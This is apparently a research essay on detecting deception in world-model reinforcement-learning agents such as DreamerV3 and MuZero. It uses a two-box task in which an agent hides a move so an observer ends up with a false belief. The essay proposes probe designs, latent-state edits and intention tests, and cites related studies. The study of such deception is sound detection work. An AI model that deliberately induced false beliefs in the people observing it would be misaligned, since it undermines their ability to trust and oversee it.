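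Training on the observer's actual beliefs can favour the wrong probe, because it penalises a faithful one in exactly the rounds where the agent is wrong about the observer. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people ever mislabel the training data, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies their mistakes. With the boxes, the agent's mistakes have this effect. Suppose the shutter has a hole in plain view, but the agent has never learned that observers can see through holes. Dreamer's latent state may record the hole, since the decoder has to reconstruct it, while the model still predicts that the observer will open the left box. A faithful probe would report 0.9 for "left". The observer has seen the move and gives "left" 0, so a probe that checks for the hole would fit the labels better.

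A probe whose answers depend on the latent state may still be a simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would be very sensitive to the state, but it would not be translating anything in it.

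Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, and they consider the problem open. A laboratory experiment with a scripted observer is easier because the experimenter can decide what the agent learns about observers and then check whether the decoded belief reflects it.

### What animal experiments suggest

Psychologists have faced a similar difficulty with animals. A chimpanzee that expects a person to search the wrong box may be thinking about what the person believes, or it may have learned that people search where they last saw things. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues separated these explanations by giving apes different experiences before showing them the same events.

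Researchers let each of 47 apes inspect a barrier close up. For about half the apes the barrier was opaque, and for the rest it was see-through mesh, but the two looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched a video in which an actor saw an object go under one of two boxes and hid behind the barrier. While he was there, someone dressed as an ape moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the actor returned, the apes who knew the barrier as opaque spent more time looking at the box where he had last seen the object. The other apes showed no such bias. The difference appeared in total looking time, with usable data from 30 apes, but not in where they looked first.

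No ape had seen anyone else use the barrier, so none could have learned how people behave after standing behind it. An investigator can likewise keep the scene constant and vary what the agent has learned about the observer's view.

### Two agents shown the same scenes

The following design for world models is a proposal, not a published experiment. The experimenter trains two agents of the same type in identical surroundings, except that one meets observers who can't see through a closed shutter and the other meets observers who can. The shutter looks the same to both agents. The experimenter then replays the same recorded scenes and actions to both, saves their latent states before the observer chooses a box, and fits probes to two sets of labels, one for the beliefs of an observer whose view the shutter blocks and one for the beliefs of an observer who sees everything.

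A probe that computes beliefs from physical facts should do about equally well on both agents, since the facts are the same. If the agents represent the observer's belief, a probe should do better on each agent with the labels that match that agent's training. In this simple version, only the "opaque" labels give an informative comparison between the agents. The other labels describe an observer who sees everything and therefore believes what the agent believes, so a probe can predict that belief by reading the object's location from either agent.

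Even a clear difference between the two agents might mean only that the probe is detecting a better memory for objects. The agent that met opaque shutters had a reason to remember where the object was when the shutter closed, because that location predicted the observer's choice, while the other agent could forget it.

Using shutters of four colours removes both problems:

| Shutter colour | Observers in agent A's training | Observers in agent B's training |
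|---|---|---|
| Red | can't see through | can't see through |
| Blue | can't see through | can see through |
| Green | can see through | can't see through |
| Yellow | can see through | can see through |

Both agents now need to remember where the object started, and both meet observers with true and false beliefs. Four colours are necessary because, with only blue and green, one agent's observer would always believe the object was at the old location when the other's believed it was at the new one. A linear probe that could read both locations and one observer's belief could then compute the other observer's belief by elimination.

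Suppose the object moves after the shutter closes in every test scene, and each starting box and each colour appears equally often. A linear probe that reads only the colour and the object's two locations will score 50% on either set of labels. If agent A's latent state contains a variable for the box its observers favour, a linear probe on agent A can score 100% on A's labels but will still score 50% on B's. A probe on agent B should show the reverse.

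This is a control task of the kind that Hewitt and Liang proposed, but it closes the gap in theirs. The mismatched labels follow a rule of the same form as the matching ones and just as simple. The two rules differ only in which colours count as opaque, and the experimenter can assign those at random. Any general ability of the probe to combine facts should therefore help it equally with both sets of labels. A very flexible probe will reach 100% on both, so its accuracy won't distinguish them. The experimenter should therefore either keep the probe small or compare the number of bits that each set requires.

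If the agents encode only whether the observer is mistaken, the test scenes must include rounds in which the object stays put. Otherwise the probe can get the answer from the colour alone. With the object moving in half the rounds, a linear probe that reads the colour and whether the object moved gets an $R^2$ of 2/3 on either agent's labels. The $R^2$ on the matching labels can still reach 1, so the difference is smaller but measurable.

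Several details could spoil the comparison. An agent soon learns that hidden moves don't work behind a see-through shutter and may stop making them, so its model would have less practice with those scenes. Having a scripted character move the object during much of the training would give both agents the same experience. Networks also differ because of their random starting weights, so the experimenter should train several agents of each kind. The test scenes must end before the observer does anything that reveals its belief.

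### Predicted choices and learned cues

A preference for the matching labels would show that training had put information about what the agent's own observers would do into its latent state, but not that the agent represents their beliefs, because a prediction of their choices would produce the same result. Telling the two apart again requires observers who open the same box but differ in confidence.

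Another test changes how the observer learns where the object is. The investigator could train the probe only on rounds where the observer sees the object, then test it on rounds where the observer hears the object move or reads a label. A probe that had learned to compute beliefs from lines of sight would have no rule for sounds. If the probe still worked, that would suggest that the agent's network puts what observers learn from different sources into a common form. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) applies a similar standard to animals, by which an animal represents a mental state if it groups various causes and effects under one internal code.

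Their ravens also passed a test with a peephole they knew about, rather than a secret one. Each bird had learned to look through it to find food hidden in the next room. Later, when the hole was open and a loudspeaker played raven sounds from that room, the birds hid their food faster and returned to it less often than when no one could see in. They behaved much as they did when another raven was watching. As a group, though, they did not avoid the part of the room visible through the hole.

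The agents in the four-colour design learn from observers' choices, so they could associate each colour with a pattern of behaviour. In a harder version, closer to the animal experiments, each agent would first stand behind the shutters itself and find out which ones it could see through. Before the test, it would meet observers only in places without coloured shutters, so the test would be the first time it saw an observer behind one. If its latent state then favoured the matching labels, a learned association between colours and observers' behaviour could not explain that result.

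Failure on this version would be weak evidence about how an agent represents familiar observers' beliefs. According to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, dogs do not pass a test of this kind, although they may use behavioural cues to judge what others can see. An agent could likewise have a usable estimate of what its usual observers believe without being able to use its own experience to extend that estimate.

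### Changing the latent state

Probing can't show whether the agent uses what the probe finds. Belinkov reviews experiments that removed a property from a language model's internal states to see whether its performance suffered. In one, removing a property that a probe could easily read made little difference to performance. An investigator therefore needs to change the decoded belief and observe what the world model predicts next.

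For a linear probe with the output $\hat y = w \cdot x + b$, the smallest change to the latent state that makes the probe output a chosen value $y^*$ is

$$x' = x + \frac{y^* - \hat y}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In DreamerV3, the investigator could apply this to the memory vector just before the observer chooses, draw a new stochastic vector from the prior, and let the model imagine the rest of the round. Suppose the object has moved to the right behind an opaque shutter and the investigator changes the observer's credence in "left" from 0.9 to 0.1. The agent still earns 1 if the observer opens an empty box. The possible results are:

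| What the shift changed | Box the imagined observer opens | Where the imagined object is | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | left | right | 1 |
| The observer's belief | right | right | 0 |
| The object's location | left | left | 0 |
| Both | right | left | 1 |

The investigator hopes that the observer will open the other box while the object stays where it is. Reward alone can't confirm this, because moving the imagined object to the left would also reduce the reward to 0. With Dreamer, the investigator can decode the imagined images to check. MuZero has no images to decode, but its policy could distinguish the two cases if the agent still has time to act and has separate actions for each direction. If the observer now expects the object on the right, the best action is "move left", whereas if only the object has moved, the best action is "move right".

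Zhang's experiment on the world model IRIS shows why the intended result matters. Zhang shifted hidden states in the direction of each probe's weights and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for the next image tokens changed. For every property tested in Breakout, the size of the shift and the size of the change correlated at 0.96 or higher. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the properties.

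We would expect a correlation that high from almost any direction. The KL divergence is zero when there is no shift and can't fall below zero, so for small shifts of size $\alpha$ it normally grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$. If the shifts are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4$, or about 0.97. This holds whether the direction represents the ball, the paddle or nothing, as long as it has some effect on the output. The changes Zhang measured were small, at most about 0.03 for the largest shifts, so this explanation is plausible for them.

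In the same experiment, shifting along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting along the ball's. This difference is more interesting than the correlation, but it doesn't show that the paddle moved in the predicted images, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along a single direction is a coarse intervention.

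Experiments on language models suggest that random directions would have had an effect. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that longer shifts along random directions also changed the model's predictions more. Features found by sparse autoencoders always had more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random, but some had less effect than random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses both random directions and the main directions of variation in the activations as baselines.

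For the boxes, one fair control would be to shift the latent state by the difference between the states of two unrelated rounds, after removing any component along the probe's direction and scaling the remainder to the length of the belief shift. The four-colour design allows a second control, in which the investigator shifts agent A along the direction fitted to agent B's labels. Neither control should make the imagined observer switch boxes as reliably as the matching direction does.

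The Othello experiments come much closer to this standard. Nanda and colleagues used their probes to change a square from "yours" to "mine", then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Edits that emptied a square reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The network's predictions therefore changed to closely match the edited board.

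The only similar evidence about others' beliefs comes from language models. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* tested its models on pairs of stories that differed only in whether the main character noticed a change, such as a coworker swapping oat milk for almond milk. It then shifted activations during the test, with these results when the question was what the character believed:

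| Model and direction of shift | Correct when the belief is true | Correct when it is false | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no shift | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Character's belief | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Character disagrees with the facts | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no shift | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Character disagrees with the facts | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

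In Mistral, probes on some attention heads (components that move information between words) predicted the character's belief with more than 80% accuracy. But shifting activations along the direction for that belief had no useful effect. The direction that worked was relative, as in Othello, and marked a statement as true for the character but false in fact.

The same kind of shift made DeepSeek better at false beliefs but worse at true ones, so the share of pairs it got completely right was almost unchanged and slightly below the random control. The shift may have made DeepSeek more likely to treat any character as mistaken, without helping it tell which ones were. In the two-box example, an investigator should likewise apply the shift to rounds where the observer is right as well as rounds where it is wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the models' representations of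 others' beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt, while those of the facts were fairly stable. Tests on a world model should therefore vary the background, the starting positions and the look of the boxes.

A successful shift could have changed only a stored prediction of which box the observer will open. To check, the investigator could give the imagined observer several ways to act on its belief, such as glancing at a box, pointing to it or opening it. A shift in the belief should change all of these actions consistently. If only the opening changes, the probe has probably found a predicted action instead.

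A failed shift also has several possible explanations. The model may store the belief in more than one place, or the shift may create a latent state unlike any that occurred in training. The model may also use the belief in some situations and a shortcut in others. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game of Othello, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly. Edits to the board representation still controlled its predictions in those positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so a network can have a shortcut available and still respond to the fuller representation.

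## Reading what the observer will believe after an action

When the agent decides whether to move the object, the relevant belief is the one the observer will have later, when it opens a box. To read the agent's prediction of that belief, an investigator can run the world model forward under the planned action and apply a probe to the imagined states. The investigator could instead train a probe to predict the later belief directly from the present latent state and the planned action. But that probe would have to learn how each action affects observers, so a good score would be little evidence of what the agent expects.

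### Sampling futures from Dreamer

For DreamerV3, the procedure would have four steps:

1. Run the agent up to the decision and save its latent state.
2. Fix the actions from then until the observer chooses, such as "move the object, then wait".
3. Let the model imagine the round, drawing the stochastic vector from the prior at every step, and repeat this several hundred times from the same saved state.
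4. Apply the probe to each imagined state just before the observer opens a box, and keep every answer.

Many rollouts are needed because each one shows only one possible future. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.2, the event will occur in 20% of 500 rollouts, give or take about 2 percentage points.

Suppose there is an even chance that the observer will lean round the shutter during the move, in plain view of the agent. Half the imagined futures then end with an observer who assigns "left" a probability of 0.9, and half with one who assigns it 0. As before, the average, 0.45, matches neither observer's belief. An observer who did assign "left" 0.45 would open the right-hand box and find the object, so the agent would expect no reward, when it should expect to succeed half the time.

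Averaging the latent states before decoding is no better. A linear probe gives 0.45 again, and a nonlinear probe could give almost any value, because the averaged state may be unlike any state the model produces.

Rollouts only separate futures that the agent expects to be able to tell apart. Dreamer's stochastic vector encodes the next observation, so two rollouts differ in what the agent would see. If the shutter hid the peeking from the agent as well, the rollouts would all look the same, and each imagined state would have to contain the even chance within itself. A probe that outputs one number would then return 0.45 every time, which looks like a confident forecast of an undecided observer. The binned probe described earlier, which gives a probability for each level of the observer's confidence, avoids this if the investigator pools its answers over all the rollouts:

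| | The agent would see a peek | The agent would not see it |
|---|---|---|
| One-number probe | 0.9 in half the rollouts, 0 in the rest | 0.45 in every rollout |
| Binned probe | Certain of 0.9 in half, certain of 0 in the rest | Even chance of 0.9 or 0 in every rollout |
| Binned probe, pooled | Even chance of 0.9 or 0 | Even chance of 0.9 or 0 |

DreamerV3 also adds some spread unrelated to the observer. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into each of the network's discrete distributions so that the model never becomes completely certain. With 32 discrete variables, more than a quarter of imagined steps contain at least one value drawn from the uniform part, and so do about 80% of five-step rollouts. Most of these draws probably change some minor detail, but a few could change whether the imagined observer was fooled or peeked. A belief that appears in only 1 or 2%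 of rollouts may therefore be an artifact of the uniform mixing.

### Whether the spread is too wide or too narrow

In theory, Dreamer's imagined futures should vary too much, because the recurrent state-space model's training doesn't revise its earlier state in the light of later observations. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) illustrates this with a person who claims to have a hamster in a box. You believe the claim, and then a cat jumps out. You should conclude that the person lied, but the model has to keep the hamster in its earlier state and learn that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. With the boxes, if an observer peeks without the agent noticing and then opens the right-hand one, the model would tend to learn that observers who have seen nothing sometimes choose correctly.

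Becker and Neumann confirmed the effect in a small linear system with a four-dimensional state. Training under Dreamer's assumptions substantially overestimated the system's randomness, while training that took later observations into account recovered the true amount. Their demonstration leaves out the deterministic memory vector, so the size of the effect in a full DreamerV3 agent is uncertain.

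Other world models have the opposite problem. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced a world model for robots and found its predicted spread too narrow by one to four orders of magnitude, although the robot's training method discards this uncertainty estimate. *CaliBench* (2026) found that leading video world models put too much probability on too few futures, even when each future looked realistic. An investigator therefore has to check the particular model's predicted frequencies against what happens. For example, across rounds in which half the rollouts contain a peek, the observer should actually peek about half the time.

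If the check fails, the investigator shouldn't correct the spread to match reality, because Dreamer's actor learned from futures drawn from this same prior. If observers peek twice as often in those futures as they do in reality, the actor learned to act around observers who peek that often, and the exaggerated figure is the better guide to what the agent expects.

### Latent rollout consistency

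A probe may work well on real latent states while the model's predictions of later states are poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the quality of the predictions separately, with a score they call latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The model starts at the beginning of a recorded episode and predicts its own latent state $H$ steps ahead, given the actions but no further observations. The score compares this prediction with the latent state that the model infers when it does see the observations:

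$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert x_e - \hat x_e \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert x_e - \bar x \rVert^2}$$

Here $x_e$ is the inferred state in episode $e$, $\hat x_e$ is the predicted one, and $\bar x$ is the average inferred state over all episodes. As with a probe's $R^2$, perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the average scores 0.

As described earlier, their nonlinear probes read present positions well, and velocities somewhat less well, in three simple control tasks. The rollouts were often much worse, and they had little connection with how well the agent performed. These are some of the results for swinging up a pole on a cart:

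| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, exact physical state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, exact physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, exact physical state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 scored 865 even though its model's 30-step predictions were nearly worthless, while LeWM predicted well over 30 steps but scored 195. DreamerV3's consistency after 10 steps was only 63.8% when it learned from images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which train for a task, may learn shortcuts, or that their policy and value networks may contain predictive information that the explicit model lacks. LeWM has no policy network to supplement its model, and 30 steps of good prediction are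 not enough to plan the whole swing.

The comparison probably favours LeWM, because the test episodes came from a random policy, as did half of LeWM's training episodes. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on experience gathered by their own policies, so some of their inconsistency may be due to unfamiliar actions. Even so, an agent could learn to fool observers reliably while the futures decoded from its world model were wrong. Those futures would then be a poor guide to why it acted.

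Testing the probe more carefully on real states would not reveal this problem. In one experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true cart simulator as its model and added noise to the simulator's transitions. Reward and LRC both fell, but linear and nonlinear probes kept an $R^2$ of 1 at every noise level because the physical state was directly available. When they instead left the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder, LRC collapsed while decoding stayed accurate and reward could stay high. These constructed cases used no learned world model, but they show that noise in either the transitions or the encoder can lower LRC.

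LRC gives more weight to parts of the latent state that vary more. If one observer's belief accounted for 1% of the variance and the model predicted it no better than by guessing its average, LRC would fall by only 0.01. An investigator interested in that belief should therefore compare the probe's output on imagined states with its output on the corresponding real ones.

For observers, it would also be better to score the probability that the rollouts assigned to the belief the observer turned out to have, because even a perfect model can score poorly when that belief depends on chance. Suppose the observer peeks in half the rounds and nobody can predict which. A perfect model's average forecast is 0.45 in every round, which is also the average outcome, so it scores 0. A single rollout from the same model scores −1, because its guess and the outcome vary independently. Gonzalez Laiz and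 Schneider had less of this problem because they used deterministic tasks and averaged 500 rollouts for DreamerV3.

### The states in MuZero's search tree

MuZero (Schrittwieser et al.) has no prior to sample from. Its dynamics function always returns the same next state for a given latent state and action, so the search tree branches on the agent's actions but not on chance. If the observer has an even chance of peeking, the single state that follows "move the object, then wait" has to represent both futures. The agent's expected reward there is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the observer never peeked but opened a box at random, and MuZero could represent the two situations identically because its model only has to be value-equivalent. A binned probe will recover the even split between observer beliefs of 0.9 and 0 only if training happened to preserve it.

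MuZero has an advantage for the investigator because it searches ahead before each move, and its search tree contains the predictions it computed for that decision. DreamerV3 chooses an action without looking ahead, so the agent never ran the rollouts in the procedure above. For each node in MuZero's tree, the investigator can save the actions that lead to it, its latent state, its predicted value and its visit count. The nodes to probe are those just before the observer chooses.

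Without an image decoder, it is hard to check what a node represents. A probe fitted to root states may also fail deeper in the tree, because predicted states can lie in a different region of latent space. De Vries and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the loss, which has no term that makes a predicted state match the state the model would compute once the agent got there. They propose either penalizing the squared distance between the two states or training a decoder to reconstruct observations from predicted states. Both remedies change the agent, so they suit laboratory studies better than the inspection of an already trained agent.

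A probe fitted directly to predicted states, labelled with what the observer went on to believe, could learn to correct the agent's mistakes, like the probe described earlier that checks for a hole in the shutter. Training the probe on real states and then applying it unchanged to predicted ones avoids this, provided that the two kinds of state are similar enough.

### What decoded MuZero states look like

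In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with an image decoder to decode its predicted states. They used Go on a 9-by-9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. For the Atari games, they also trained predicted states to resemble encoded ones. They unrolled the model for five steps during training, as in the original MuZero, then decoded states up to 20 steps ahead and compared them with what really happened.

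In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurred by step 20. Decoding was worse in the Atari games, especially for small moving objects such as the ball, the ghosts and Pac-Man. When Guei and colleagues reduced the images to a few dimensions and plotted whole games, the board-game predictions followed the true course even after long unrolling, but in the Atari games only predictions made five steps ahead did. Predictions were also generally worse for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered. For the boxes, these results suggest keeping the interval between the move and the observer's choice within the number of steps the model trained on.

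The decoder didn't greatly change how well the agents played. Agents with a decoder were 89 Elo points stronger in Go and 49 in Gomoku. They scored 359 in Breakout, compared with 383 without the decoder, and 4,529 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 3,733. But the latent states can still differ between agents that play similarly well. The decoder's loss pushed the network to store whatever appears in the image, and ordinary MuZero isn't trained with that loss. Finding an observer's belief in an agent with a decoder therefore would not show that a standard agent represents it.

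The decoder may cause some of the errors. In Breakout, the ball could be missing from the decoded image even when the state was computed from the current screen rather than predicted. The agent averages 359 points, so it must track the ball somehow, and its policy uses the same latent state. The decoder probably left out the ball because it is only a few pixels wide and omitting it adds little to the average error. A decoder trained on whole scenes could omit an observer's glance for the same reason.

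Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of a search tree in Gomoku. The decoded boards were clear for legal positions but blurred after an impossible move, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after the game had ended. Yet the predicted values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. MuZero can therefore predict the right value at a node whose decoded contents make little sense. A blurred scene at a node is a reason to be wary of any belief decoded from the same state.

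The agents could play well with an inaccurate model partly because the search averages values over many nodes. In Go, averaging the predicted values over 15 or 30 successive steps greatly reduced the error compared with single predictions, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. Very large searches made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Since MuZero's choice depends on these averages, a belief decoded from one node is weak evidence about the reason for a move. The investigator should read every relevant node and give more weight to those the search visited more often.

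### Forecasts for actions the agent does not take

In the intention test for the boxes, an investigator compares the model's forecast for the hidden move with its forecast for an open one. But a trained agent may rarely move the object in the open, and its model is likely to be least accurate about actions the agent rarely takes.

Jinke He and colleagues measured this in MuZero agents trained on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. From each of many situations, they took every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) and compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the sequence would actually bring. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern held in all three games and seemed to grow stronger with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

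Another of their tests used each agent's model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. The models were most accurate about policies from their own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the test looked five steps ahead instead of ten. All three games were deterministic and fully visible to the agent, and none involved another agent's beliefs, so errors in predicting what observers will believe may differ in size. The cause of the errors, a lack of data about untried behaviour, would also affect those predictions.

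MuZero's search usually avoids the problem by staying with familiar actions. At each node, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value so far, $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, $N(a)$ counts its visits, $N$ counts visits to all actions at the node, and $c$ is about 1.25. He and colleagues found in Cart Pole that guidance from the policy network kept the search on sequences where the model was more accurate. When they removed this guidance and the value network, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

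The same formula means that the tree may contain no forecast for the open move. Suppose the policy network gives the open move probability 0.01, the hidden move has an estimated value near 1, and untried actions start at 0. After 50 simulations, the open move's score is 1.25 × 0.01 × √50, or about 0.09. After 800, it is still below 0.4. Without any noise that training adds to encourage exploration, the search never tries the open move. The investigator can apply the dynamics function to the open move by hand, but the agent did not make that prediction when it chose.

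Dreamer-style models can have a similar weakness. *AD-WM* (2026) points out that a model can predict well on the actions in its data but be useless for comparing actions. If each step changes little, a model that ignores the action and predicts no change will have a small error but give every plan the same score. If an agent makes a hidden move in 95 of 100 rounds, a model could always forecast that the observer will favour the box where the object started. It would rarely be wrong, but it would give the same forecast even for an open move.

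Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, studied pairs of actions that lead to futures that look alike but differ in something hidden. In one task, a robot pushes an object that may be out of sight, so the same image can follow a hit or a miss. They measured how often two imagined futures with different hidden outcomes lay further apart in latent space than two with the same outcome, where chance is 0.5. A Dreamer-style model scored 0.69 on this task and 0.67 in a maze whose corridors look the same. A model trained specifically to separate such futures scored 0.84 and 0.86 and succeeded more often at both tasks.

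Until the observer opens a box, one who noticed the move may look just like one who didn't, so the imagined states for the two could also lie close together. A probe might still separate them, because Zhou and Zhang measured distance in the whole latent state, and a probe can pick out one direction that contributes little to that distance. Unlike the other models, their improved model also received the hidden outcomes as labels during training, so part of its advantage may come from the extra information.

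With a scripted observer, an experimenter can test the agent's forecasts for open moves by freezing the agent, forcing it to move the object in full view, and comparing the imagined beliefs with the observer's real ones. Forcing open moves during training might improve the forecasts. In *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026), training on two action sequences per situation instead of one raised one accuracy score from 44% to 89%, and more sequences did not raise it further. But an agent trained on forced open moves has experience that the original agent lacked, so its forecasts are not evidence of what the original expected.

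The comparison between actions should also hold chance events constant. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, note that imagining each alternative afresh mixes the effect of the action with the effect of chance. Suppose the observer has an even chance of peeking after the object has moved. After a hidden move, its credence that the object is on the left is 0.9 without a peek and 0 with one. After an open move, it is 0.1 without a peek and 0 with one. If the investigator imagines the two actions separately and subtracts the open-move credence from the hidden-move credence, the difference is equally likely to be 0.8, 0.9, −0.1 or 0. In a quarter of the pairs, moving the object openly appears to leave the observer more convinced that it is on the left. If the observer either peeks after both actions or after neither, the difference is 0.8 without a peek and 0 with one. The average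 is 0.4 either way, but the second comparison separates the effect of the action from the effect of chance.

Kim and colleagues built models that take a recorded outcome and predict how a different action would have changed it. They point out that several accounts of how chance enters an environment can fit the same probabilities. The choice between these accounts doesn't affect averages, which are all their training method needs, but it could affect a claim about a single round, such as "this observer would have found the object if the agent had moved it openly".

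### Wrong forecasts and misread forecasts

A decoded forecast can be false and still be a correct reading of the agent. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which builds on Dreamer 4, separates errors that arise in the encoder, the dynamics and the decoder. When the agent forecasts an observer's belief, the encoder might miss a hole in the shutter, or the dynamics might wrongly predict that nobody looks through it. In both cases the agent's forecast is wrong, and a faithful probe should report that wrong forecast. If the error comes from the probe itself, the decoded forecast doesn't show what the agent expects.

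*CyberWorld* (2026) trained a world model to defend a computer network and decoded its predicted futures during an attack. The predictions tracked the rough state of the machines but were less reliable about events that depended on the attacker's unobserved progress, such as new alerts. An observer's belief is similarly hidden, so it may be among the first things a long rollout gets wrong.

One precaution is to measure the probe's accuracy on real states it hasn't seen. *LePlanner* (2026) did this for two image decoders. One reproduced new images almost perfectly, with a similarity score of 0.9991 out of 1, so the researchers took its pictures of imagined states as evidence about the world model. The other was only 3.7 times better than predicting the average image, so they did not attribute the blur in its pictures to the world model. The next check is to run the probe on predicted states.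 In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a decoder trained on states computed from real images still produced recognisable scenes from predicted states, so a complete loss of visual information probably didn't cause the failures being studied.

The world model's other predictions offer a more direct test. Suppose the probe says that the observer will give "left" 0.9 after a hidden move, but the observer looks through a hole and opens the right-hand box. The two explanations have different consequences:

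| | The agent expected the wrong thing | The probe misread the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Box the imagined observer opens | left | right |
| Reward the model predicts | 1 | 0 |
| Model's surprise at the real choice | large | small |

In DreamerV3, the investigator can measure surprise as the divergence between the prior and the posterior when the agent sees the box open. If one discrete variable records the choice and the prior gave "right" a probability of 0.02, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. If the prior gave it 0.98, the divergence is 0.02 nats. For MuZero, the investigator can compare the predicted reward with the real one. These checks test the predicted choice, so they won't detect a probe that outputs 0.9 when the agent expects the observer's belief to be 0.6.

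An agent may have no settled expectation about an action it never takes. The probe will still return a number, because the network produces a latent state for any action and the probe can be applied to any latent state. Training several agents from different random starting weights would help to identify such cases. If their forecasts for the hidden move are similar but their forecasts for the open move vary widely, the open-move forecasts probably reflect how each network happens to extrapolate, and the investigator shouldn't treat them as what the agent expected.

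## From a decoded forecast to a verdict of deception

On the traditional definition, the hidden move is deceptive only if the agent expected the observer to end up with a false belief and made the move for that reason. Showing this requires a reading of the agent's own belief, a reading of its forecast of the observer's belief, and evidence that the choice depended on the forecast.

### The two boxes, through to a verdict

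When the shutter closes, the agent and the observer still agree about where the object is. The investigator should therefore read the agent's own belief and its forecast of the observer's belief from the same later imagined state, just before the observer opens a box. Suppose the agent is almost certain of "right" after either move, and expects the observer to assign "left" a probability of 0.9 after a hidden move but 0.1 after an open one. The agent then makes the hidden move.

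An agent with no interest in the observer could produce these readings. To rule that out, the investigator can change the forecast for the open move from 0.1 to 0.9 and see whether the agent still prefers to hide the move. In MuZero, this means editing the nodes that follow the open move, letting the model recompute the reward, and running the search again with equal starting probabilities for the two moves. The open move's value should rise from 0 to 1, equal to the hidden move's. To break the tie, the investigator also adds a bonus of 0.1 for moving openly. An agent that hid the move to keep the observer fooled should now move the object openly. With the bonus but without the edit, it should still hide the move, because hiding earns 1 and moving openly earns only 0.1.

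DreamerV3 doesn't search before acting, so editing an imagined future can't change its next action. The investigator could instead train a fresh copy of the actor on imagined rounds in which the observer always favours "left" after an open move. If the copy learns to take the bonus and move openly, then the forecast made hidden moves more rewarding during training. This result would be good evidence of how the agent developed the habit of hiding its moves, but weaker evidence of why it made this particular choice.

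With either agent, the experimenter can also bring in observers who open the left box whatever they have seen. Ward and colleagues use this kind of guarantee to test for intention, but one of their own examples shows how it can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, in English, that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because guaranteeing the knowledge changed its behaviour. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the explosive. Similarly, an observer who always opens the left box might look or behave differently, and the agent might be responding to that.

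If the agent passes these tests and the script confirms that the observer did assign "left" a probability of 0.9, the verdict is deception, at least under definitions that don't require a deceiver to supply evidence.

### A near miss

Now suppose the object is a battery and the right-hand box is a charger. The charger works only while the shutter is closed, and a battery placed in it earlier loses some charge. The agent earns 1 for a full battery and 0.8 for one that went in too early, and nothing depends on which box the observer opens. This agent also waits for the shutter, moves the object and may foresee that the observer will be wrong about it. The rewards show the difference:

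| Agent's action | Deceiver, ordinary observer | Deceiver, observer who always opens left | Charging agent, either observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move it openly | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Move it behind the shutter | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the bonus of 0.1, the deceiver switches to the open move when the observer is sure to open the left box. The charging agent would earn only 0.9 by switching, so it keeps hiding the move. The charging agent foresaw the false belief but did not intend it, like Bob in Ward and colleagues' example, who foresaw that his fire would destroy Alice's car.

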